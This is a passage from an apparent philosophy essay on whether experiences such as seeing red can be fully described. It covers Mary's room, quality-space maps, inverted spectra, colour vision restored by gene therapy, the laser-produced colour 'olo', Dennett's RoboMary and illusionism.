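They prove that the average length of this program cannot exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the information that Alice's words leave out even for someone who knows how her brain works
- the length of the shortest program that could work out how her brain behaves from how Bob's behaves
- a constant.

This upper limit on the difficulty is lower when two brains are more similar, which fits the common view that people find it easier to share experiences with others like themselves. For Alice and Bob the upper limit may be very high, but the actual difficulty could still be low.

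Ji and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Mary in her black-and-white room. They argue that knowing how a brain should respond to red does not enable Mary's own brain to respond that way, and they consider this closest to the view that she gains an ability when she first sees red. This account is plausible, but it does not attribute her ignorance to lost information. If Mary has memorised a complete description of Alice's brain, her own brain contains that description, and a fairly short program could presumably extract it. By Ji and colleagues' measure, she would have nearly everything needed to reconstruct Alice's experience, but she still would not know what red looks like.

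They also say that every experience can in principle be described, even to a listener who knows nothing about the speaker, because some program of finite length could produce it. In their model, however, the program would produce numbers that represent the experience. Someone without colour vision who has memorised the colour codes already has numbers that represent shades.

### The wish to be understood

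Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, try to explain why the loss of detail bothers people. They argue that humans evolved a drive to make others understand their inner states. This drive leads people to invent words, pictures and other public symbols, but symbols can never capture everything people sense. By their figures, the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits a second, whereas someone reading silently takes in about four words, or 190 bits, a second. They argue that experiences feel ineffable because people keep attending to this "inevitable leftover" in the hope of finding better ways to express it.

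As evidence for the drive, they cite the neurologist Oliver Sacks's description of Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at eleven without any language and seemed to yearn for it. They also contrast humans with apes, which can sometimes tell when they are uncertain but do not invent signals to convey what their inner states are like. This contrast is weak evidence, because apes also lack human language and so may be unable to share their experiences even if they want to.

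The leftover also cannot fully explain why people think experience is beyond physics. No ordinary description captures every fold in a crumpled sheet of paper, but nobody concludes that the paper is mysterious. Fernando and colleagues could answer that people do not long to make others understand a sheet of paper. That explains why people care about the leftover, but not why they think physics cannot explain it. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that their account neither proves nor disproves that experience goes beyond the physical facts.

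Theories designed to explain Mary's ignorance better explain the limit of kind. If knowing what red is like is an ability, a longer description will not supply it. The same is true if the knowledge requires a concept that contains an experience of red, because descriptions do not contain experiences. But neither theory explains why the taste of pineapple is harder to describe fully than the shape of a square, even to someone who knows the taste well, so we also need an account of lost detail.

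### Whether my blue is your blue

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, describes a further limit on comparing experiences. He calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable method to establish whether different people in a given group have the same one. Suppose two people look at a clear sky. They can check that they both call it blue, that they see light of the same wavelength, and perhaps that similar groups of neurons are active in their brains. Kleiner argues that none of this establishes whether their experiences of the colour are the same. He gives awe as another example, because people can name several varieties they have felt, but no existing procedure can show that one person's awe is the same as another's.

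Some philosophers expect neuroscience to eventually provide a method for comparing different people's experiences. Kleiner replies that scientists could not test a theory about a particular aspect of experience unless they could already identify that aspect in different people. A physicalist might say that scientists could first test the theory on one person's experiences over time and then extend it to others. However, they would then be inferring how people's experiences compare from the theory's success, rather than comparing them directly.

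Kleiner holds that any ineffable aspect of experience is also non-collatable, meaning that people can't compare it with one another. But comparing experiences is different from conveying them. If scientists proved that two people see the same blue, a blind person would still not know what blue looks like. Two people who have eaten pineapple can usually remind each other of the taste by naming the fruit, even if neither can prove that it tastes the same to both.

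People can compare the relations between their experiences more easily than the experiences themselves. They can agree that orange looks more like red than like green, even if orange itself looks different to each of them. In a passage Kleiner quotes, Chalmers credits this point to the philosopher Moritz Schlick, who held that we can communicate the form of experience but not its content. The form includes the similarities, differences and relative intensities among experiences, and the content is the quality of each experience in itself.

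Schlick's distinction between form and content locates the limit of kind in content. But if language can express only form, nobody can state a fact about content or say exactly what a description of form leaves out, so one may doubt that there are any facts about content.

### Beetles and aliens

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, things that keep changing, or nothing at all. People could still use the word in the same way, so the word cannot serve in their language as a name for whatever is in the box.

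Wittgenstein also imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. The writer has no standard for telling whether today's sensation is the same as the earlier ones or only seems the same. Wittgenstein thought that "S" therefore has no correct or incorrect use, and so has no meaning.

In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, a paper mainly about AI systems that imitate people, Shanahan (2024) applies these remarks to unfamiliar minds and concludes that words for experience get their meaning only from what is public, such as behaviour, bodies and brains. This does not imply that sensations are unreal, and Wittgenstein wrote that a sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either".

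Shanahan illustrates his view with octopuses, which people concluded were conscious without having to enter their minds. In 2022 the United Kingdom passed a law recognising octopuses as sentient, after a review of evidence about their behaviour and nervous systems. Divers who had spent years among them had also come to regard them as conscious.

He then imagines that explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that the cube is running a simulated world with an agent inside it, and engineers find a way to put an object they control into that world. People could then interact with the agent, as divers do with octopuses, and might come to speak of it as conscious.

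Shanahan thinks that if an alien's behaviour remained completely unintelligible, however long people studied it, the language of consciousness would not apply to it, and there would be no hidden fact about what it is like to be the alien. His phrase "void of inscrutability" refers to the region of possible minds that are too unlike ours for this language to apply.

Nagel held the opposite view, that some facts may be impossible to express in any human language. His example of the Martians provides a reply to Shanahan. If the Martians found human behaviour unintelligible and reasoned as Shanahan does, they would wrongly conclude that there was no fact about what our experience is like.

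Shanahan could answer that humans have a shared language for their experiences, so they can express these facts even if the Martians cannot understand them. But an alien we cannot understand might also share a language with its own kind. A solitary alien without language is a harder case, because Shanahan has to say that there is no fact about whether it feels pain. A realist about experience can say that there is such a fact, even if nobody can ever state it. Kleiner takes a similar position about humans, that even when no public method can distinguish two experiences a person might be having, there is a fact, for that person, about which one they are having.

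Wittgenstein's remarks give good reason to doubt that "pain" gets its meaning from an object that each speaker inspects alone. But concluding that there are no inexpressible facts also requires assuming that every fact can be stated in a public language, which the realist denies. Shanahan holds that when people agree about whether something is conscious, the truth of the matter is nothing more than that agreement. He admits that this makes it hard to explain how anyone could disagree with the prevailing view.

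### What testimony and fiction can teach

People often try to tell others what an experience is like. Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam War veteran, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for politicians who might send them to fight. But the philosopher L. A. Paul holds that stories, testimony and theories are not enough to teach someone what a truly new kind of experience is like.

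Cath argues that such books can still succeed in part, because knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees. He distinguishes three grades:

- **Bronze:** Someone has learned truths about how war feels but cannot connect them with any similar experience of their own.
- **Silver:** Someone who has never been to war understands such truths partly through similar experiences. An ambulance officer, for example, may have treated terrible injuries and comforted people in shock.
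- **Gold:** Someone knows how war feels from having been there.

Testimony can pass on bronze knowledge, which comes in degrees. A reader who has learned only about the distress of war knows less than one who has also learned that combat can cause elation. Testimony cannot directly pass on the ability to imagine war, but it can help people develop it. A book can show the ambulance officer which of her memories are relevant and how combat differs from them. In this process, which Kind calls imaginative scaffolding, people start with experiences they have had, then add, remove or change parts until they can imagine one they have not had.

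A higher grade does not guarantee a better ability to imagine. Someone who has often been in a room but cannot form mental images may be worse at imagining it than someone who has only seen a photograph. The ambulance officer might also feel sure she knows what combat is like and be badly wrong, and she has no memory of combat to check her imagination against.

Silver knowledge requires some similarity between the new experience and familiar ones. War and parenthood involve many emotions and sensations, so most adults have some familiar experiences to start from. But Kind suggests that some simple sensory experiences may have no parts or structure, though she thinks it is unclear whether any such experiences exist. If seeing red is one of them, nothing in Mary's black-and-white life would help her imagine it.

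Locke said that a single colour or taste is hard to put into words because it has no parts to describe. He may have been wrong about pineapple, whose flavour seems to combine sweetness, sharpness and a smell. Someone who has eaten mangoes and lemons may be able to imagine it roughly from a good description, but only because they already know similar tastes.

### Whether ineffability threatens physicalism

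Physicalists and non-physicalists widely regard experience as ineffable, according to the abstract of a talk at AAP (2026), a philosophy conference. They disagree about what follows from this.

Physicalism is compatible with our inability to describe every detail of an experience. Nobody could describe the position of every molecule in a glass of water, but the water is still physical. If Ji and colleagues are right, anyone whose brain compresses information before they speak will be unable to report everything it has processed.

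The limit of kind, which may seem more serious, resembles a limit on teaching physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, in words. A manual can explain that a cyclist stays upright by steering into a fall, but someone who has only read it will probably still fall off.

As Coleman objected, learning to ride involves finding out how it feels to balance. But other examples do not involve learning how something feels. Reading about the measles vaccine does not make anyone immune to measles, and reading about weightlifting does not build muscle. Descriptions fail in these cases because reading them does not cause the necessary changes in the body. If knowing the taste of pineapple requires changes in the brain that normally come only from tasting it, physicalists should expect descriptions to fail there too.

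The difficulty of putting experiences into words is therefore not by itself a reason to reject physicalism. It isn't a reason to accept it either, because a non-physical experience could be just as hard to describe. The comparison with cycling also doesn't close the explanatory gap. Someone who has learned to ride can reread the manual and understand why steering into a fall works, but someone who has tasted pineapple can reread the physical account and still not understand why those brain processes should taste like that.

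## How much can be described to someone who has never had the experience

At the end of his paper on bats, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that beings who could not have them would understand. We normally think about what an experience is like by imagining having it, and he wanted concepts that do not depend on imagination. Such concepts would apply to bat sonar, but he suggested we could begin with humans and try to explain to someone born blind what it is like to see.

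Nagel expected that any attempt to describe an experience to someone who has never had it would eventually reach "a blank wall", but he thought we could describe much more than we do now. The structure of perception seemed to him the most promising thing to describe, and he guessed that whatever we can describe this way might also be easier to explain physically. He saw little use in comparisons between the senses, such as the one Locke's blind man made between scarlet and the sound of a trumpet.

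That comparison may convey slightly more than Nagel allowed. *Aligning sensations* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2026) traces it through many later writers and artists, including Oscar Wilde and Wassily Kandinsky, and discusses data from 31 people who do not see colours when they hear sounds. Red was among the colours they most strongly associated with the trumpet, whereas the similar-sounding trombone and French horn more often go with purple, brown or blue. The link may exist because scarlet and trumpets are both rousing, or because trumpets remind people of soldiers in scarlet uniforms. If it is emotional, a blind person who hears the comparison may learn something true about how scarlet affects people, but still not how it looks. Spence and Di Stefano know of no research on whether someone born blind who gained sight would pick out scarlet as the colour that matches a trumpet.

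### What any creature with experiences could understand

The philosopher Andrew Lee argues in *Objective Phenomenology* that Nagel's project can partly succeed. He counts a fact about experience as objective if understanding it does not require the ability to have any particular kind of experience. His definition ignores limits of intelligence, because most animals cannot understand mathematics and nobody concludes from this that mathematics is subjective.

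Lee first explains why many facts about what experiences are like are not objective. We can form a concept of an experience by attending to it when we have it. We can also extend or combine concepts we already have, much as in Kind's imaginative scaffolding. In David Hume's example, someone who has seen many blues may be able to form a concept of a missing shade between two of them. But all these methods start from experiences the person can have. If a bat's sonar experiences are different enough from all of ours, we can't form concepts of them by extending or combining the concepts we have of our own.

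Structural facts are different. They concern how experiences are related or what parts they have, and leave out what any of them is like in itself, much as Schlick separated form from content. Examples are that one experience is part of another, or that a certain kind of experience varies in three ways. Understanding such a fact takes only two things:

- **The general concept of experience.** Any creature that has experiences has what it needs to form this concept.
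- **Structural concepts such as part, number and distance.** Mathematics and physics use the same concepts, and Nagel took physical facts as his model of objectivity. We do not need experiences with a given structure to understand it, since people can understand the idea of a space with a trillion dimensions.

Lee imagines aliens with two kinds of experience that humans lack, F and G. F-experiences have exactly the same structure as our colour experiences, while G-experiences vary along seven dimensions instead of three. If we learned this, we would still not know how either kind feels, but we would know that G-experiences vary in more ways than our colour experiences do.

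One might object that this is not knowledge of what the aliens' experiences are like. Lee replies that it rules out some possibilities. He adds that a list of qualities would be incomplete too, because someone who knows only that an experience includes red and green does not know how the colours are arranged. But we could also describe the arrangement, whereas Lee accepts that no number of purely structural facts would fully convey what an experience is like. His account therefore suggests where Nagel's wall is: we can describe the structure of any experience to anyone, but its quality only to someone who can have similar experiences.

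Lee is less hopeful than Nagel about explanation. Suppose we know every physical fact about a creature and also know that it is conscious. Its experiences might vary in only one way and have no parts, or they might vary in ten ways and have many parts. Lee argues that neither hypothesis follows from what we know, so there is an explanatory gap even for structure. In practice, the creature's behaviour and brain organisation might strongly favour one hypothesis. Lee accepts that we can gather such evidence, but we would be using it to infer the most likely structure, not deducing it.

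### A map of four experiences

Lee's main example of structure is a quality space, a map in which the distance between two experiences represents how different they seem. The best-known quality space is for colour, and its dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can build such a map by asking people how similar pairs of colours look, then placing the colours so that the distances match the answers.

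Imagine a map of only four experiences, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring. Neighbours are a distance of 1 apart, and opposites (A and C, or B and D) are 2 apart. If someone erased the letters and we had to restore them using only the distances, A could go in any of the four places. C would then have to go opposite A, and B could go in either of the two places left. There are therefore eight ways to restore the letters, and the distances give us no reason to prefer any of them.

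Irregularities in the map reduce the number of ways:

| A to B | B to C | C to D | D to A | Opposites | Ways to restore the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second map, A and B are the only pair 1.5 apart. We can put every letter back where it was, or exchange A with B and C with D, without changing any distances. In the third map this exchange no longer works, because it would make B and C 1 apart instead of 1.2. The map now has no symmetry, so each experience has a unique description. For example, only A has distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 from the others.

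A reader of the third map can therefore say exactly which experience is A, but still does not know what A is like. The same numbers could be the distances in miles between four towns. Adding that A, B, C and D are experiences rules out the towns, but the four could still be smells, sounds or sensations that no human has ever had.

The map is more useful to someone who has had some of the experiences on it. If a reader knows what B, C and D are like but has never had A, the distances between A and the others may help her imagine it, as with Hume's missing shade of blue. She would be using the map to extend the qualities she already knows from experience.

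### The inverted spectrum

Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both people would have learned to call violets "violet", so they might never discover the difference. Philosophers call this kind of case an inverted spectrum.

Symmetry matters here because it could hide an inversion. Suppose everyone's colour experiences formed the regular ring in the first map, but one person had A where others had C, and C where others had A. That person would still agree with everyone else about how different any two colours look. In the third map, any swap would change some of these judgements of difference. If someone had A and B swapped, two objects that look 2 apart to other people would look only 1.2 apart to them.

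Lee describes the human colour space as asymmetrical, so an inverted spectrum should affect how similar people judge colours to be, although the effect might be too small to notice. But asymmetry rules out only a rearrangement of the same experiences. Another person might have entirely different experiences, like the aliens' F-experiences, arranged exactly as our colour experiences are, and comparing the distances between colours could not reveal the difference.

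Some philosophers would deny that this last case makes sense. On their view, being red is just having a certain place among the colours, so anything with that place must be red. The third map does not refute this view, but its defenders have to explain why someone who knows A's exact place still seems to have something to find out.

### What people born blind know about colour

People can learn a good deal about the structure of colour without seeing it. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people mentally arrange colours in a circle.

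Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has studied whether blind people learn only which words go together, such as "banana" and "yellow", or also learn why things have the colours they do. In one experiment, Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of manufactured objects. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that in a study by the group, people born blind understood, much as sighted people did, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

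Bedny presents the result as a challenge to Locke's view, under which a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but could not really understand colour. If understanding colour means being able to reason about it, the evidence counts against Locke. But Locke's own point was that words could not give a blind man the idea of scarlet, which these studies did not test.

Ordinary language may not convey the structure in full either. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* (2024) compared two maps of the same materials, one based on people's judgements of how the materials looked and the other on verbal descriptions. The maps matched for broad categories but not for individual samples. A blind person who learned about materials only from such descriptions might therefore have a map that is accurate for broad categories but not for individual samples.

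### Seeing a colour for the first time

Some people with achromatopsia have come close to Mary's position in real life. They have no working cones, the cells in the eye that detect colour, and see in blurry shades of grey. *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues, 2023) describes four people with an inherited form of the condition who had received gene therapy in one eye. Standard tests found no sign of colour vision afterwards, but the patients consistently said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different.

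In *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, McKyton told DeMarco that one patient had sent her a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, said it looked as if it were glowing, and asked what colour it was. Another said red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen, "like a different dimension". According to Eyes On Eyecare (2023), patients also said that red things shone.

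The researchers designed three new tests for these patients, who were three adults and a seven-year-old child:

- **Lightness.** The adults judged the lightness of colours much as people without working cones would. With the child's treated eye, red looked lighter than before.
- **Detection.** The patients looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of varying brightness. They could find a red one with the treated eye but not with the untreated one. Two of them could detect only red, one could also detect yellow, and one could detect red, yellow and cyan.
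- **Search.** People with typical colour vision notice a red circle among grey ones almost at once. The patients took a long time, and longer still when there were more circles.

Because the grey stripes varied in brightness, the patients could not have found the red one by brightness alone. The treated eye must have given them some information about colour. Their new experience is harder to describe. McKyton and colleagues conclude that the patients' colour perception is different from typical colour vision and much more limited.

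Like Marianna, who saw colours without knowing which was red, the patient with the bedspread needed further information to learn which colour she was seeing. But she did not have Mary's complete physical knowledge, and someone who can only tell red from grey has no orange or green to compare it with. Her experience of red may therefore have few of the relations that would let her place it on the colour circle. The case does not show whether someone who knew the full structure of colour, and then gained normal vision, could recognise red unaided.

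The patients described red in terms of experiences they already had, such as glow and depth. A sighted reader can understand these words but cannot tell how closely the patients' experience resembles the reader's own.

Other treatments have also had limited success so far. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports strong evidence of new signals from the cones reaching the visual cortex in two of four treated children, aged 10 to 15. According to *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy* (2025), two company-sponsored trials did not meaningfully improve sharpness of vision or sensitivity to light.

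### A colour outside the natural range

People with normal vision can see a new colour too, though one much closer to the colours they already know. The eye has three types of cone, S, M and L, which respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. Their ranges overlap, so any natural light that stimulates M cones also stimulates at least one of the other types. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to stimulate M cones alone, which produced a colour the researchers called "olo".

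The team first identified the type of each of the 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of retina. Their equipment then tracked the eye's movements and aimed about 100,000 tiny pulses of laser light a second at individual cones. Five people took part, three of whom co-wrote the paper. They looked at a fixed point and saw a small square of colour slightly to one side of it.

To measure the colours, the participants adjusted an ordinary coloured light until it matched the square. They made 222 matches for olo and other colours. In the tests with olo, everyone had to dilute it with white light before it would match the most saturated natural blue-green, so olo was more saturated than any colour in the natural range. On a scale of 1 to 4, the participants always rated its saturation as 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for natural light of a similar hue. As a control, the researchers aimed the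 pulses two cones away from their targets, and the square then took on roughly the ordinary colour of the laser.

The participants called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish". A reader with normal colour vision who is told that olo is "a blue-green more saturated than any you have seen" can try to imagine it by extrapolating from familiar colours. Someone without colour vision would learn from the same description how olo relates to other colours, but would have no experience of colour to extrapolate from. It is unclear how well even a reader with normal colour vision can imagine olo, because only someone who has seen it could check.

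Ren Ng, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that he had expected the colour to look like "the greenest green you never saw" and was surprised when it looked blue-green. He knew which cells the laser was meant to stimulate and still guessed the wrong hue. His mistake is not evidence of an explanatory gap, because he was far from knowing every physical fact about his visual system. Fong and colleagues also estimate that only a third of the light absorbed by cones went to the targeted ones, so nobody has yet seen the pure olo that Ng was guessing about.

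### Matching colour maps without labels

Researchers can compare two people's colour maps to investigate whether the two experience colours the same way. They would normally start by matching one person's red with the other's red, but this assumes part of what they want to find out. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their colleagues avoid the assumption by removing the colour labels from the maps.

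*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) used people's judgements of how similar 93 colours looked. A computer received two tables of distances between the colours, without the colours' names, and searched for the pairing that made the tables agree best.

Suppose two people both have the third map of A, B, C and D. If we pair each experience with its counterpart, all six distances agree. If we pair A with B and C with D, two distances are wrong by 0.2. Squaring these errors and adding them gives a mismatch of 0.08, so the computer would choose the first pairing. With the regular ring, eight pairings would fit perfectly, so the computer could not choose between them. Small errors in people's judgements could also hide a mismatch as small as 0.08, so the method needs a map that is irregular enough.

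Kawakita and colleagues aligned the maps from groups of people with typical colour vision without using labels. Their results also suggest that the structure is different for colour-blind people. But each map represented a group, and averaging could hide an unusual individual. According to the University of Tokyo, the team had not yet compared individuals when the paper appeared in March 2025.

*New Scientist* called the research "the strongest evidence yet" that people have the same subjective experiences of colour, but *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, an article on the Institute of Art and Ideas website, disputes this. The alignment is some evidence against a widespread rearrangement of colours, but not against a complete replacement, which would leave every distance between colours the same.

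A matching map does not guarantee that both sides have experiences. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2024), by the same group, reports similarities between the colour maps of people and of language models, AI systems that learn mainly from text. This result does not imply that the models see colours. Text may also leave out things that people use when they think about colour. *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (Savchuk, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put questions such as "What colour is anger?" to people and to a model trained only on text. The article suggests that direct perception, and not only language, may be important for reasoning about colour.

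### Whether matching structures explain anything

Tsuchiya and his colleagues call their approach the qualia structure paradigm. They cite in its support the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through their relations to one another. The lemma implies that two objects with the same relations to everything in their category have the same structure. If the same is true of experiences, we could characterise red completely by its relations to all other experiences.

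But the theorem does not show that experiences are like this. It treats objects as equivalent if they have the same structure, whereas the question about the inverted spectrum is whether two experiences with the same structure could feel different. Someone who thinks they could will say the theorem characterises red's place among other experiences but not its quality.

A related dispute concerns integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. In an August 2026 chapter, *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Tononi and three other supporters of the theory compare it with Tsuchiya's approach (Hendren, Grasso et al., 2026). They point out that matching relations are necessary for two experiences to be the same but are not direct evidence that they are.

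Hendren and colleagues also raise a problem that the mathematician Max Newman identified in 1928. Saying only that some things stand in relations with a certain structure tells us almost nothing, because we can usually find or invent such relations. For example, we can take any four stones, assign each pair a number from the third map and call that number the "distance" between them. To avoid this, we have to say that the distances in a colour map measure how different the colours look. But then a reader can fully understand the map only if they already know what it is for things to look different.

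According to integrated information theory, all quality is structure, but the important structure lies within each experience rather than in its relations to others. The experience of visual space, for example, has parts that we can notice by introspection. The theory identifies this inner structure with a structure of causes and effects in the brain. Red would also have an inner structure, which would explain why it seems closer to orange than to blue.

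Hendren and colleagues think this identification explains more than earlier ones did. They think a theory that starts from physics and then pairs brain processes with experiences will always seem to end in a "brute identity", however well the two sides match. Supporters of integrated information theory start from features they find in every experience, then ask what a physical system must be like to have corresponding features. Hendren and colleagues think this approach makes the identity intelligible.

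This may explain why the physical system and the experience have similar structures, but it does not obviously explain why a system with the right causal structure should feel anything. If the theory looks only for physical structures that match experience, we should expect it to find some, and we can still ask why those structures come with experience. Levine raised the same kind of question about pain and C-fibres.

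The claim about red is also hard to test at present. Hendren and colleagues say that people cannot break red into parts by introspecting, and they call its proposed inner structure "just a placeholder for now". They suggest looking for this structure with colour maps like Kawakita's. Researchers would work out the causal structures of the brain cells that respond to different colours, then look for a pattern in them that reproduces the similarities people report.

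If they succeed, someone born blind could study the structure of red in as much detail as anyone else. If all quality is structure, her description of red would then be complete, although she might still be unable to imagine it. If Lee is right that structural facts can't fully convey what an experience is like, she would have a much more detailed description but still not know how red looks.

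## Whether anything is really left unexplained

Many people assume that someone could know every physical fact about seeing red and still not know how red looks. Daniel Dennett denies that anyone has ever shown this. He thinks that when people try to imagine complete physical knowledge, they imagine much more limited knowledge and correctly notice that it would not be enough.

In Dennett's story, Mary's captors try to trick her with a blue banana on her release, and she is not fooled. Dennett (2005), in *Sweet Dreams*, complains that most readers missed his point, which was that Mary had already worked out exactly what it would be like for her to see blue. When an imaginary critic asks how, he answers that she used a proof with 4,765 steps. He has no such proof, but he says his opponents have no argument that one is impossible and say only that "surely" Mary would be surprised.

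The philosopher William Lycan argued against Dennett that when people try to say what seeing blue is like, they end up saying "it's like *this*", and that nobody could deduce that kind of knowledge from impersonal scientific information. Dennett replied that Lycan had shown only that the task is hard. He said a few words can tell someone who has never seen or touched a triangle what to expect, while novelists may need a few thousand to convey Paris by moonlight. Describing red might take a few billion, he suggested, but Mary could read and understand them all.

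If descriptions of a colour fail only because they lack detail, a longer description could help. Locke thought the problem was different in kind, because a colour has no parts to describe, as a triangle has sides. Dennett suspects that colours only seem simple. He compares them to the torn edge of a Jell-O box that has been ripped in two. Almost the only way to detect the edge's shape is to fit it against the other half. The shape seems to defy description, but only because it is so complicated. The comparison does not settle whether red is like the torn edge, which is the point in dispute.

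### RoboMary

To show how Mary might use her knowledge, Dennett replaced her with a robot. RoboMary is a Mark 19, a model that normally sees in colour, but her makers gave her black-and-white cameras. The rest of her hardware is normal. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She learns everything about the colour vision of other Mark 19s, including the code they all use for about a million shades.
2. She writes a program that adds colour to her own camera images. When she looks at a ripe banana, the program finds the usual code for ripe bananas and inserts it in the right part of the image.
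3. She compares the numbers in her colour registers, which briefly store the colours of whatever is in front of her, with those of other Mark 19s looking at the same objects. She corrects hers until they match.
4. Engineers install colour cameras, and she turns her program off. She notices no difference, and has to check that the new cameras are there.

Some critics will object that robots have no experiences. Dennett answers that this objection assumes physicalism is false, since human beings are robots of a sort on his version of physicalism.

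A better objection is that RoboMary is already seeing yellow from the second step onwards, so she learns what yellow is like by having the experience, not by deducing it. Dennett first answers that Mary may use her imagination however she likes, and that RoboMary is doing no more than that. He then changes the story to avoid the objection.

In the new version, unbreakable software locks RoboMary's colour registers to shades of grey, so she can neither see nor imagine anything in colour. She looks at a ripe tomato and records her total response, A, which includes everything that the sight of it causes in her. She then builds a model of herself without the lock and works out the model's response, B, to the same tomato. She notes every difference between A and B and adjusts herself until she is in B. State B is the state that an experience of red would have caused in her, and is not itself an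 experience of red. Dennett concludes that she now knows what seeing red is like, and that nothing will surprise her when the lock comes off.

The last adjustment, in which RoboMary puts herself into state B, is suspicious because her model already contains every fact about B. If she already knows what red is like, she has no need to enter B. If she doesn't, then complete information was not enough, and she had to give herself the after-effects of an experience she never had. Lewis could accept that, because he thought someone could learn the smell of a skunk through surgery. But a priori physicalists hold that reasoning from P to Q is enough, without any such change to one's own state.

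Dennett could reply that RoboMary already knew what it is like to see red before the adjustment. He says nobody has explained how this knowledge differs from knowing everything one would think, say and do on seeing red. If there is no difference, the model had already given her the knowledge, but then the story illustrates his functionalism without supporting it. *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) similarly traces the flaw to functionalism, and in particular to Dennett's view that nothing settles what an experience really is.

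### Why Jackson changed his mind

In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson explains that he came to side with science against his intuitions. He thought the case for physicalism was strong enough to show that the knowledge argument must go wrong somewhere, and he wanted to find out where.

Jackson could not accept a posteriori physicalism, the answer that most physicalists give. He draws a comparison with the temperature of a gas, where the motion of molecules explains everything the gas does. Suppose our concept of temperature did not tell us that temperature is whatever makes the gas behave this way. Then we would have no reason to say that the gas has a temperature, which is molecular motion, rather than that it has molecular motion but no temperature. Jackson concludes that physicalists who believe in experiences must hold that truths about experiences follow from physical truths by reasoning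 alone. The comparison is open to question, because we believe in temperature on the grounds that it explains what gases do, but people do not seem to infer their own pains from anything.

Jackson's solution starts from how people describe their experiences. Someone watching a red ball roll to the left will use the words "red" and "moving". These words describe how the experience represents the world, since the experience itself is neither red nor moving. A mental state can represent something that does not exist, as a belief in fairies does. So if redness seems to be a special quality with no place in physics, it follows only that experience represents such a quality, not that anything has it. Jackson now thinks he used to mistake a property that experience represents for one that experience has.

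In an interview with Tony Sobrado, *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (2025), Jackson uses the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. It makes sense to ask whether they look 10% or 20% different in length, but this is asking how much the lines would have to differ for the experience to be accurate. Nobody supposes that the experience contains two unequal things.

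Jackson also explains why colours seem non-physical. The surfaces that look red to us share a feature in how they reflect light, but a scientist would need many measurements to find it. Vision detects it at a glance, much as it detects a round shape, so colour looks like a simple quality of the surface. Since no simple physical quality matches it, people conclude that colour is not physical.

There is a difficulty here about belief. Someone with closed eyes can believe that there is a round, red object in front of them, and this belief represents the same thing as seeing it without feeling the same. Jackson lists five features that distinguish seeing from merely believing:

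- Sight represents a great deal at once, including colour, shape, place and motion.
- Its parts cannot be separated. A sentence can mention an object's colour and leave out its shape, but sight cannot.
- It represents the object directly, whereas a reader learns about the object from marks on paper.
- It represents the object as affecting us from where it is.
- It has its own functional role, which is to change what we believe without being a belief.

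He says that a state with all these features has its feel "for free". When Mary is released, she enters such a state for the first time and gains the abilities Lewis described, but she learns no new fact about the world.

Jackson's list needs to explain why a state with these five features feels like anything. In her room, Mary could learn that seeing red has all of them and still wonder what it is like. Jackson replies that when she later says "seeing red is like *this*", there is no further property for "this" to refer to. But that follows only if the five features are enough to explain the feel, and he gives little support for this. He points out that a reader who pictures a football match from a written account has to fill in the scorer's size and shirt colour and the position of the goal. This suggests that images contain more detail than prose, but it does not show that the detail produces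 the feel.

Jackson told Sobrado that this view of experience, called representationalism, dissolves the explanatory gap. He added that he still feels the force of his old view and sometimes has to remind himself of the case against it.

### Illusionism

Jackson insists that there is something it is like to see yellow, and offers a theory of what that is. Keith Frankish thinks physicalists should go further. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), he compares experience with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. There are three ways to respond to someone who seems to have this power, and he finds the same three in the debate about experience.

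| Response | Objects seem to move by thought | Experiences seem to have a feel that physics cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| Radical realism | They do, and physics needs new forces | They do, and science needs radical change |
| Conservative realism | They do, through known forces such as electromagnetism | They do have a feel, but it is physical |
| Illusionism | They do not, and we should look for the trick | They do not, and we should explain why they seem to |

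Frankish accepts that people are conscious but denies that conscious states have phenomenal character. According to Closer To Truth's *Frankish’s Illusionism*, he regards these states as real functional states of the brain that allow flexible, intelligent behaviour. He thinks introspection gives us a partial and distorted picture of very complex brain states, representing each of them as a simple feel.

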